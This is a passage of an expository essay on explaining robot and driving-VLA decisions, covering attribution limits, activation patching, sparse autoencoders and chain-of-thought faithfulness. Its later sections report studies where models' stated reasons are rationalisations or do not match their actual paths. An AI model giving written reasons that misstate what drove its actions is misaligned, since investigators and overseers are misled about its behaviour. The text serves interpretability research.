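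Two hypothetical robots brake with a force between 0 and 1 that depends only on the distance *d* to an obstacle, from 0 to 20 metres. A sensible robot uses 1 − *d*/20, so it brakes harder when the obstacle is closer. A dangerous one uses *d*/20, so it brakes less. At 10 metres, both brake with a force of 0.5, which is also their average force if all distances are equally common in the baseline. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the force at 10 metres and the average force, which is zero. Distance is the only input, so it scores zero for both robots, even though it fully determines how hard they brake and moving the obstacle closer has opposite effects on them.

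People do interpret Shapley values close to zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that concluded from such values that certain eligibility rules had made no difference to patients' survival.

The general theorem is about anyone who tries to infer from an attribution how a model behaves near a particular input, for example whether it responds to a certain feature. *Sensitivity* is the chance that they notice a response when there is one, and *specificity* is the chance that they report none when there is none. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. For any method whose scores add up as SHAP's do and treat non-interacting inputs separately,

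sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so in the worst case the attribution is no better than the coin. The proof shows that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, because one can adjust what the model does far away until the score comes out right. This requires a flexible class of models, which includes most neural networks but not simple weighted sums.

Attributions might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular and three made up of images. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in nearly every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much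 on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and an investigator wants to know about a whole pedestrian.

They recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change in ten features can shift the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At GR00T N1's speed, 20,000 runs would take about 21 minutes, which is short enough for an accident investigation. These error rates may not hold for a robot, however, because its network's output may change faster than its input.

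*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions also fail when features are correlated, even for extremely simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features carry overlapping information. For the two-weight robot with its bottle and familiar table, a ranking that is faithful to each trained copy has to change from copy to copy. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the task in general, but less of a problem for an accident investigator, because only one copy was in the robot.

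### When the explainer has something to lose

Explanations are most useful when everyone involved wants the correct one, as when engineers debug their own robot. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the person giving the explanation doesn't want it used against them. Their main example is a bank that has refused a loan, but a robot maker facing a recall or a lawsuit is in much the same position.

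They argue that such an explainer doesn't need to lie, because it can choose from many defensible explanations. It also chooses the method and its settings, such as how much weight LIME gives to distant copies. In a German dataset of loan applicants with 20 features each, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. A bank could cite an applicant's savings and leave out an equally valid explanation that mentions something embarrassing.

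The explainer can also choose the model. On one diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations even where they agreed. In the loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another. The explainer can choose the baseline too, meaning the group a person is compared with. In a toy example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved nearly all the credit from one feature to the other by comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group.

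An outside examiner who can run the model could check the explanations, but Bordt and colleagues point out that such an examiner doesn't need the explanations, because they can test the model directly for any behavior of concern. For a robot, this means access to the policy is more useful to an examiner than saliency maps from the company.

Bordt and colleagues go further and claim that a complicated black box generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. That is true if a reason must be a unique division of credit among the inputs. But the question "Would this robot have braked if the camera had detected nobody?" has a definite answer for the two braking robots, whatever method or baseline is chosen. Even for a policy that starts from random noise, the answer is a definite probability of braking. Much of the ambiguity disappears when someone other than the explainer sets the question.

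### When each movement changes the next image

A loan program makes a single decision, but each action a robot takes changes what its sensors measure next. An input that barely affects one movement can therefore still determine where the robot's arm ends up.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied policies that had learned to control simulated robot arms from human demonstrations. Malili added random errors to the object's reported position during training, and the policies learned to discount it. They could do so because the demonstrators had steered towards the object, which made the arm's own position a clue to the object's location. In policies trained to pick up a can with errors of about 12 mm, shifting the reported position had only a quarter of its usual effect on the next movement. A saliency map for that movement would make the reported position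 look unimportant.

Now suppose the report is wrong by 10 mm throughout the task. In a simplified version, the policy first shifts its estimate of the can's position by a quarter of the error, or 2.5 mm, and the arm moves to match. The arm's position had been a clue to where the can was, but it now reflects the policy's mistaken estimate. Each further step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the estimate is off by 4.4 mm after two steps and 9.4 mm after ten. Malili tested 15 policies and found that, in all of them, the false report affected where the gripper finally closed more than it affected a single movement. Eight policies followed the false report completely.

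Scoring inputs on whole episodes can avoid this trap. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) did this for a VLA on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO. They divided each task into phases and treated each kind of input (two camera views, the arm's position and the instruction) in each phase as a player in the Shapley formula. To remove a player, they replaced that input for that phase with an average image, an average arm position or an empty instruction, then let the robot continue from wherever it ended up.

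Half of the tasks had five phases, and so 20 players. Trying every combination would take about a million episodes per task, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 episodes. They then removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how far success fell. Their Shapley ranking scored 0.810 (higher is better), compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on the immediate change in movement. A plain "but for" test, which removes each input once and reruns the episode, scored 0.780 using about 20 episodes, and its difference from the Shapley ranking was not statistically clear. The Shapley ranking was better at finding a few inputs that could produce success by themselves, though every method did badly at this.

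Kim and Park also found inputs from different times that can serve as backups for each other, like the two sensors in the either-sensor robot. In pairs that appeared to overlap, the later input normally raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, but by 8.2 points when the earlier one was missing. A "but for" test on the later input alone would have understated its importance.

These experiments require a simulator and a robot that can restart from the same position. Kim and Park analysed only tasks that the robot had completed, whereas investigators mostly have to explain failures. Less demanding methods still work one step at a time. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), for example, highlights what a simulated robot relied on at each step of a route and checks how strongly the predicted action depends on the highlighted regions. This tests whether the explanation is faithful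 to the robot's decision at that step, but the cause of a wrong turn may lie several steps earlier.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes from problems like these that people should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models for high-stakes decisions. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, one could throw away the black box and use the explanation.
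2. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust a particular one, or the black box it describes.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much, as the maps of the husky and the flute do.
4. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the model.
5. Readable models can usually be as accurate as black boxes.
6. When the stakes are high, a flawed decision costs more than the extra work of building a readable model.

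The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogate models, which approximate the black box over a range of inputs, but not to statements about a single case. For example, "The both-sensor robot would not have braked without the camera" is exactly right, even though it can't replace the robot's program.

The claim about accuracy is the most controversial. Rudin calls the trade-off that MIRI described a myth. She criticizes a well-known graph of it from an American defence research programme because it has no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her best counterexample is a learned model with three rules, which was about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The model predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. When Rudin worked on predicting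 failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by 1% at most on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

Age and earlier offences mean something before any learning starts, unlike single pixels. Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful features and concedes that deep learning has "major performance gains" in computer vision. She maintains that vision models can still have some forms of interpretability built in without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed so that people can trace its decisions to separate patches of the image. The maps of these patches change greatly when random weights replace the classifier's own, as they should. That makes the maps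 more trustworthy, but a person who knows that a patch counted towards "pedestrian" still doesn't know what the network found in it.

So Rudin's premise looks strong for some parts of a robot and doubtful for others. A readable controller may do as well as a network when its inputs are distances, speeds and positions, and the short evolved formulas of Hein and colleagues sometimes did better. But deep networks have a real advantage in extracting those quantities from camera images, and a readable model that misses pedestrians would not make the robot safer.

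Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. In a driverless car, this rule might forbid an opaque planner but allow an opaque pedestrian detector. Her less strict proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A company could test a weak alternative to make its black box look necessary, but Rudin expects the risk of criticism to encourage careful comparisons.

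## Looking inside a robot's network

If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian, investigators can edit her out of the recorded image and run the network again. If the output stays the same, they know that she made no difference to it, but not whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and didn't use that information. Better detection would fix only the first fault. To tell the two faults apart, someone has to look at the activations inside the network. This kind of work is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models and have only recently tried them on robots.

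### Present but unused

A *linear probe* tests whether particular information can be read from a network's activations. A researcher records the activations in many situations, labels each situation (pedestrian or no pedestrian, for example) and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the sum also predicts well on recordings not used in the fitting, the activations contain that information. In the two-unit network that stored three features as arrows, a probe could find the arrow for "pedestrian" without anyone knowing it beforehand.

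The network may still not use the information. Suppose a tiny policy has an activation *h*₁ for "there is a bottle on the left" and another, *h*₂, for "the instruction says left", and computes

reach left = 1·*h*₁ + 0·*h*₂

A probe can read the instruction from *h*₂ perfectly, but changing *h*₂ never moves the arm.

Real VLAs can come close to this. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five of them in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, and used probes to identify, with over 99% accuracy, what kind of instruction a model had received. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction.

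π0.5 does need its instruction for some things. On ten simulated tasks that share one scene, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% when the instruction was blank. On tasks where the scene gives more away, it fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name didn't measurably change where the gripper ended up, and concluded that π0.5 needs a name to get started but doesn't use it to decide where to go. This seems too strong for the ten tasks in a shared scene, because only the instruction distinguishes them and π0.5 usually does the right one.

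Probes can also be accurate for uninteresting reasons. One probe on GR00T N1.5 predicted with 96.4% accuracy whether a run would succeed. It may only have recognized the task and learned that some tasks fail more often than others, since another probe identified the task every time.

### Swapping activations

*Activation patching* tests whether activations affect the output. A researcher runs the network on an original input and on a corrupted one, for example with "left" changed to "right" in the instruction, and saves the activations from the original run. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones. In the version that Wulff and Cangelosi use, the effect of layer ℓ is

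effect(ℓ) = *M*(corrupted run with original *a*ℓ) − *M*(corrupted run)

Here *a*ℓ stands for the layer's activations, and *M* is a measure of the output, such as the error in the predicted movement. Restoring one layer is a counterfactual test inside the network. If it removes most of the error, that layer carries information the movement depends on.

Exact patching takes an extra run for every layer and position. *Attribution patching* is a cheaper approximation that needs only two ordinary runs and one pass backwards through the network to calculate slopes, as in training:

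effect(ℓ) ≈ (original *a*ℓ − corrupted *a*ℓ) · (slope of *M* at corrupted *a*ℓ)

If the layer has many activations, the estimate is the sum of each difference multiplied by its own slope. The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same between the corrupted value and the original one. Suppose a robot's braking force is *a* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and *a* is 3 in the original run and 0 in the corrupted run. Exact patching restores *a* to 3 and raises the force from 0 to 2. But at *a* = 0, a slight increase in *a* doesn't change the force, so the slope is 0 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0 instead of 2.

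Wulff and Cangelosi checked the approximation, attribution patching, against exact patching on two VLAs. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst disagreements came from reversing directions in the instruction. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching gave an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave a strongly negative one. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Validating attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 would therefore not have revealed that it fails on π0.5.

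They mainly asked which changes to an instruction matter. They took 10,000 recorded steps from long LIBERO tasks and replaced words with synonyms, vaguer terms ("fruit" for "apple") or the names of objects that were not in the scene. They also reversed directions and removed the instruction. Reversing directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models, though the estimates for π0.5 are unreliable. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

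These effects don't show whether either model understood the instruction. *M* measures the distance from the movement in the original demonstration, even when the altered instruction is for the opposite movement. The error would therefore be large whether a network correctly followed "right" or was merely confused by the change. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this, and also that they never had the robot carry out the altered movements.

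### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert, the part that produces the movements, while it did one task successfully. They then put the robot in a different scene with a different instruction and, at every step, replaced the activations in two of the expert's layers with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. The robot completed the new task in only 2.6%.

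To decide which task a movement followed, they compared directions:

Δ = cos(movement, recorded task) − cos(movement, instructed task)

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A positive Δ counts in favor of the recorded task. The headline figures exclude ties, defined as differences of 0.05 or less.

| Model | Followed the recorded task, ties left out | With ties counted |
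|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%, by gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The figures in the first column aren't comparable, so they can't be used to rank the models. X-VLA's figure drops from 99.8% to 39.5% because 60% of its steps were ties. GR00T N1.5 scores 57.0% on commanded movements and 6.7% on the gripper's actual movements, although the second figure also comes from fewer episodes.

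SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. The figure was 78.6% when the researchers overwrote SmolVLA's action expert, as they had with π0.5, and 25.6% when they overwrote its vision-language backbone. The intervention was also weaker than on π0.5, because it replaced only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on.

To find out what score damage alone would produce, Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size as the recording into π0.5. The arm usually failed at its task, and its movements were closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about the same as a coin toss. π0.5's 99.6% is far above that, but the averages for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are not.

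The arm can score high without reproducing the path exactly. When the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, 87% of episodes in one test still counted as following the recorded task. A stricter measure compares the shapes of whole paths. By that measure, 87% of π0.5's episodes were closer to the recorded task than to the instructed one, but on long tasks the figure was only 46%.

### Places or objects?

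The same team repeated the experiment on a real UR10e robot arm running π0.5. When they injected a recording of block stacking while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. With the two tasks swapped, it completed the recorded task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. The arm never did the wrong task without an injection, and did so once in 48 runs when the team injected random numbers instead.

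They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and let go. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. When two blocks had changed places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues infer that the injected activations encode a path to a place rather than a task such as "pick up the toy", and that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object. The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow, because of where they injected the activations.

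π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and the recording replaced the output of the last one. Hardly any computation comes after it, so the live camera images had almost no way to influence the movement. In simulation, when the researchers also reused the random noise from the recording, the network produced exactly the recorded movement. A robot that could locate every object perfectly would also reach for the old position if someone played back its final computations.

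The runs without an injection show more about the robot's normal behaviour. In those runs, the arm reached for the object in its new position. This fits Singh and Kanjilal's results in simulation, which also suggested that π0.5 makes some use of an object's actual position. By the last layers, π0.5 has converted that position into a movement, as any robot must at some point because its motors need movement commands.

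An edit earlier in the network is a better test, because the remaining layers still have to find the object in the live image. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words, then added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of its backbone. This direction was the average difference the true instruction makes to those activations. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 139 for the true instruction. This is good evidence that the direction carries most of the information about the goal. The same edit never worked on SmolVLA, which needed a separate change at each word position, and even those separate changes had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT.

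### A list of directions

Probes and patches require someone to guess in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to produce the list of directions that a network doesn't come with. It is a second, simpler network that learns to describe each set of activations using a few *features* from a long list, and then to rebuild the activations from that description. In the version that Grant and colleagues trained, the two steps are

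*z* = the 64 largest entries of *W*(*a* − *b*), with the rest set to zero

rebuilt *a* = *W*ᵀ*z* + *b*

Each row of *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* is a baseline. The first step measures how strongly the activations point in each direction and keeps the 64 strongest. The second step adds up those directions, each weighted by its strength. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the rebuilt activations match the originals. The list has four or eight times as many features as activations, so it has room for features in superposition.

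For the two-unit network with three arrows, a successful autoencoder would list the three arrows and describe the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as "wet road, strength 1". It would still detect no features when all three were present and cancelled out.

The features may not mean anything to a person, and several may do the same job. Grant and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and measured success on particular tasks. Success didn't change in 54% of cases for π0.5 and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. Some of those features may do nothing, but others may have backups, as the camera does in the robot that brakes if either sensor detects a person.

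### Good copies that broke the robot

Researchers usually score an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the activations it reproduces, but this can be badly misleading. π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time and has a separate set of activations for each. Grant and colleagues trained one kind of autoencoder on the average of the 50 sets, and it explained over 95% of the variance. When they replaced the network's real activations with its reconstruction, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The success rate was 81.3% with an autoencoder that treated each movement separately.

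A little arithmetic shows how a robot can fail when so little seems to be missing. Suppose an activation has a variance of 100 from one scene to another, and a variance of 4 among the 50 movements in the same plan. The average over the plan keeps 100 of the 104, or 96%. It also removes every difference between approaching an object and closing the gripper on it. (The score may be even less impressive than that, because this autoencoder's job was only to reproduce the average.)

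Averaging was harmless for SmolVLA and helped X-VLA, so there is no general rule about which autoencoder to use. Avoiding averages doesn't guarantee success either. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) didn't average over positions and explained 99.9% of the variance at one layer of an older VLA called OpenVLA, but its success rate still fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each of the seven numbers in a movement from 256 fixed steps, and a tiny error can change which step it chooses. Most of the failed runs ended with the arm hardly moving and unable to recover. With the same method, π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried.

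If an expert witness describes a robot's decision in terms of an autoencoder's features, the first question is whether the robot still works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the network's original activations. If it doesn't, the description leaves out something the robot needs.

### Turning features up and down

Jin and colleagues wanted to find the features that matter without having to interpret thousands of them by hand. They started from the movement of the gripper:

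1. They reduced each path to a few key moments, such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path.
2. They grouped similar moments into events, such as a grasp or a release, and kept the events that recur in at least half of a task's runs.
3. They ranked the features by whether their activation spikes, rises or drops at those events.
4. They switched off the top features one at a time and ran the robot again.

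In OpenVLA, switching off one of the five highest-ranked features lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points on average. Switching off features that were merely strong around the same events lowered it by about 4 points, and switching off random features didn't lower it. The ranking therefore identified features that mattered more to the robot's success.

It worked less well for π0.5. In the backbone, no single feature made much difference. In the action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its tasks, so it was hard to tell what any particular feature does. Switching off features chosen for one task also harmed other tasks about as much, so these features are probably part of how the arm moves in general.

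The method can also miss events that matter in an accident investigation. It finds events from the gripper's path, so if the path stays the same, it can miss an object slipping from the gripper or a switch from one object to another.

Turning features up produced subtler changes. At 1.5 times its normal strength, one feature made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in simulation, and another made it lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher in a different task. Every run still succeeded. The first feature came from a random sample, not from the ranking.

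Häon and colleagues did something similar without training an autoencoder. Each unit in certain layers of a VLA's backbone always pushes the network's output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on its activation. Because the backbone began as a language model, they could translate these directions into words. They selected units whose words related to slow, fast, low or high, and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average when they did this to the "fast" units than to the "slow" ones.

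In tests on a real arm running a version of π0, the "low" units produced the lowest paths and the "slow" units the smallest movements. The "high", "fast" and random units made little difference. Each result comes from only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified movements while the researchers recorded what the altered network would have done.

Both studies show that changing certain activations can change a robot's movements, but this isn't enough to establish a causal reason for an ordinary movement. Turning a feature up could make the robot lift the bowl higher even if that feature wasn't responsible for the height of an ordinary lift. To find out whether it was, one would have to switch the feature off during that lift.

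### Could this settle one accident?

Suppose a robot arm running a policy like π0.5 swings left and knocks over a glass, and the maker suspects that the network detected the glass but didn't use the information. To test this, an investigator could first use a probe trained on other recordings to check whether the activations contained information about the glass at the time. The investigator could then make a copy of the image with the glass somewhere else, run the network on it, and patch the resulting activations into a rerun of the original decision, one layer at a time.

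Because the policy starts from random noise, one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the arm goes left in 90 of 100 reruns without the patch, in 88 when random numbers of the same size are used instead, and in 10 with the patch. The activations in that layer made a large difference to this decision, and the maker's theory is wrong. If the arm still goes left about 90 times whichever layer is patched, and the probe finds the glass, the theory is much more plausible.

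This requires the exact version of the network, a way to overwrite its activations, and the images, joint positions and instruction from that moment. Reproducing the actual movement also requires the original noise. When Grant and colleagues replayed activations with fresh noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, for a movement of size 1.03.

The computing takes little time by comparison. At the speed of GR00T N1, 300 reruns of one decision take about 20 seconds. Grant and colleagues used more than 420,000 episodes and about 10,000 hours on a high-end processor for their full study, but they were trying to characterize six models. Rerunning a single decision doesn't reveal where the arm would have gone next. For that, the investigator needs a simulator or a reconstruction of the scene, especially if the fault began several movements earlier. Simulation is safer. Jin and colleagues limited the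 strength of their edits on a real arm because stronger ones can cause large, sudden movements.

A patch can also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, just as a grey rectangle over a pedestrian can. In one layer of π0.5, only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of normal ones. Injecting random numbers of the same size is a useful control for this problem, but it doesn't rule it out completely.

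An investigator could instead rely on what is already known about the model. Grant and colleagues offer some rules for diagnosing failures. If a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the backbone. They found these rules by interfering with a known part and observing the effect. An investigator has to reason in the opposite direction, from the robot's behavior to the faulty part, and the same behavior can have other causes. For example, a misaligned camera could also send an arm confidently to the wrong place.

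Averages can also hide a layer's effect on individual decisions. If restoring a layer's activations greatly improves the movement in half of all cases and worsens it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the layer affects the movement every time. An average over 10,000 steps can suggest which layer to patch first, but an investigator still has to patch that layer in the decision that led the robot to knock over the glass.

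## The reasons a robot states in words

Experiments on activations require access to the network and considerable expertise. Some newer robots write out a reason before they move, and anyone can read it. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. The term comes from work on language models, which often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm told to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. The robot first writes a plan that starts with picking up the soup, then generates its movements. The plan is correct, but the arm grasps the cream cheese.

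Some driving models work in a similar way. Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA from NVIDIA with 10 billion weights, takes in camera images, writes a sentence and then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. One such sentence, from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), is "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". If this explanation is true, it seems to be what an investigator would want to know.

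### Cause, by-product or rationalisation

These models compute the path from the text and the images together, so the path doesn't have to depend on the text. Two weights are enough to show this, as they were for the robot with the bottle. Suppose

move left = *a*·*t* + *b*·*i*

where *t* is 1 if the text contains "nudge left" and *i* is 1 if the image shows something blocking the right side of the lane. If the text and the image agree in every training example, any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit equally well.

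When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the text is a *cause* of the movement, so changing the word "left" would change where the car goes. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the text is a *by-product*, because the image produces both the sentence and the movement. Deleting the sentence would not affect the car, though it may still name the right obstacle.

A *rationalisation* gives a reason that played no part in the decision. For example, a network might nudge left because cars in its training data always did so on that kind of street, but mention a bin because sentences about nudges usually mention an obstacle. This can happen even though the text comes before the path, because the network may already have determined the movement internally by the time it writes the first word.

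### Useful text and faithful text

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two properties of reasoning. Reasoning is *functional* if it improves the robot's performance, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that selects the action. A robot that drives better after learning to write reasons has functional reasoning, but those reasons could still misdescribe how it selected its actions.

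Their causal definition of faithfulness treats the text as a series of steps, which in their own planner are a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "turn right". Someone overwrites step *k* with a different statement *z*′ and lets the model continue. The text is faithful if

P(path | step *k* overwritten with *z*′, image, earlier steps) = E[P(path | final step)]

where E is an average over the later steps that the model might write after *z*′. The left side is how the robot behaves after the overwriting, with the image still available. The right side is how it would behave if the overwritten step could affect the path only through the steps that follow, and nothing else affected the path at all. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image had originally led it to keep its lane.

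Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. The right side of the equation doesn't include the image, so the final step would have to contain everything the car needs, and "turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. It is more realistic to require that the text determine the manoeuvre and the image supply the details. Even then, a perfectly faithful car would drive on if someone replaced "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear", and most people would rather it used the image to check for the pedestrian.

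Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 samples to see whether better driving comes with better reasons. The first version had learned only from examples, while the second had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The second version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reasons were also better, but it often improved when both versions' reasons were equally wrong about the scene, and even when the first version's reasons were better.

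The paper calls this coupling "inconclusive", which seems right. The path might have improved because the network got better at carrying out the same sentence, in which case the sentence could still be a cause. Testing whether the sentence affects the path requires changing the text.

### Five edits to the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1. Each model generated its own text for a scene. The researchers then edited the text, fed it back in with the same images and settings, and recorded the new path. They used five edits:

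- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless dots of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", with the reason changed to match.
- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the way is clear.

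A network may react to any change of wording, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = *D*(path after edit, original path) − *D*(path after paraphrase, original path)

Here *D* is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. If an edit shifts the path by 0.5 m and a paraphrase shifts it by 0.2 m, the effect is 0.3 m.

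To judge whether an effect was large, they blanked the camera images for each model and measured how far the path moved, which was between 2.4 and 3.3 m on average. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance. The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, which are both collections of driving scenes.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
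|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Whether normal text is present affects AutoVLA and ORION more than what the text means. Deleting the text has large effects, but this doesn't show that the models use their reasons, because missing text may simply be an unfamiliar input.

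Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but every edit that changed the meaning moved the path more. The model apparently relies on the images when the sentence is missing and partly follows the sentence when there is one, much as RageVLA did with its list of objects.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the strongest meaning-changing edit had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is hard to interpret because some edits call for a much larger change in path than others. If a car fully followed a change from a half-metre nudge left to a half-metre nudge right, the end of its path would move by only a metre. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that drove on instead of stopping could end up tens of metres further along. In Alpamayo 1.5, the mistake edit moved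 the end of the path by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, compared with 9.3 m for blanking the cameras. A better scale for each edit would be the distance the path would move if the car fully followed the edited text.

The edited text also contradicts the image, so a car that doesn't fully follow it may just be using good evidence. Yu and colleagues cite a similar test, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions, while ORION's does not. This fits the table reasonably well, although the two groups of researchers emphasize different things. Alpamayo 1.5's text seems to partly cause its path.

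### Removing the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues also edited every camera view to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows and reflections. The model then produced new text and a new path. The researchers did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, leaving out cases where the erased object was still recognizable.

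The new texts no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text does depend on the scene. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left of the lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

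If the path is the same without the truck, the truck was probably not the causal reason for it, even if the robot's sentence gave it as the reason. This is the "but for" test again. It may be more useful to an accident investigator than editing the text, because it shows whether the truck affected the path rather than whether the sentence did. A sentence can be a by-product, with no effect on the path, and still correctly name the truck as a cause. It would not meet Foutter and colleagues' causal definition, but it would still point the investigator to the right thing to look at.

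A robot's path can also change while its stated reason stays the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that small changes to Alpamayo-R1's images can have this effect, in some cases altering the path enough to cause a collision.

### Did the car go the way it wrote?

In scenes where a model's unedited text committed it to going left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected from a coin toss.

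Road curvature could explain part of this. The researchers judged the side by how far left or right the path ended, and they don't describe any correction for bends. In the trash bin example, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. But the lane also curved right, and relative to the middle of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left. It did nudge left, which matches the model's text, but a check based only on the endpoint would have counted this as a contradiction.

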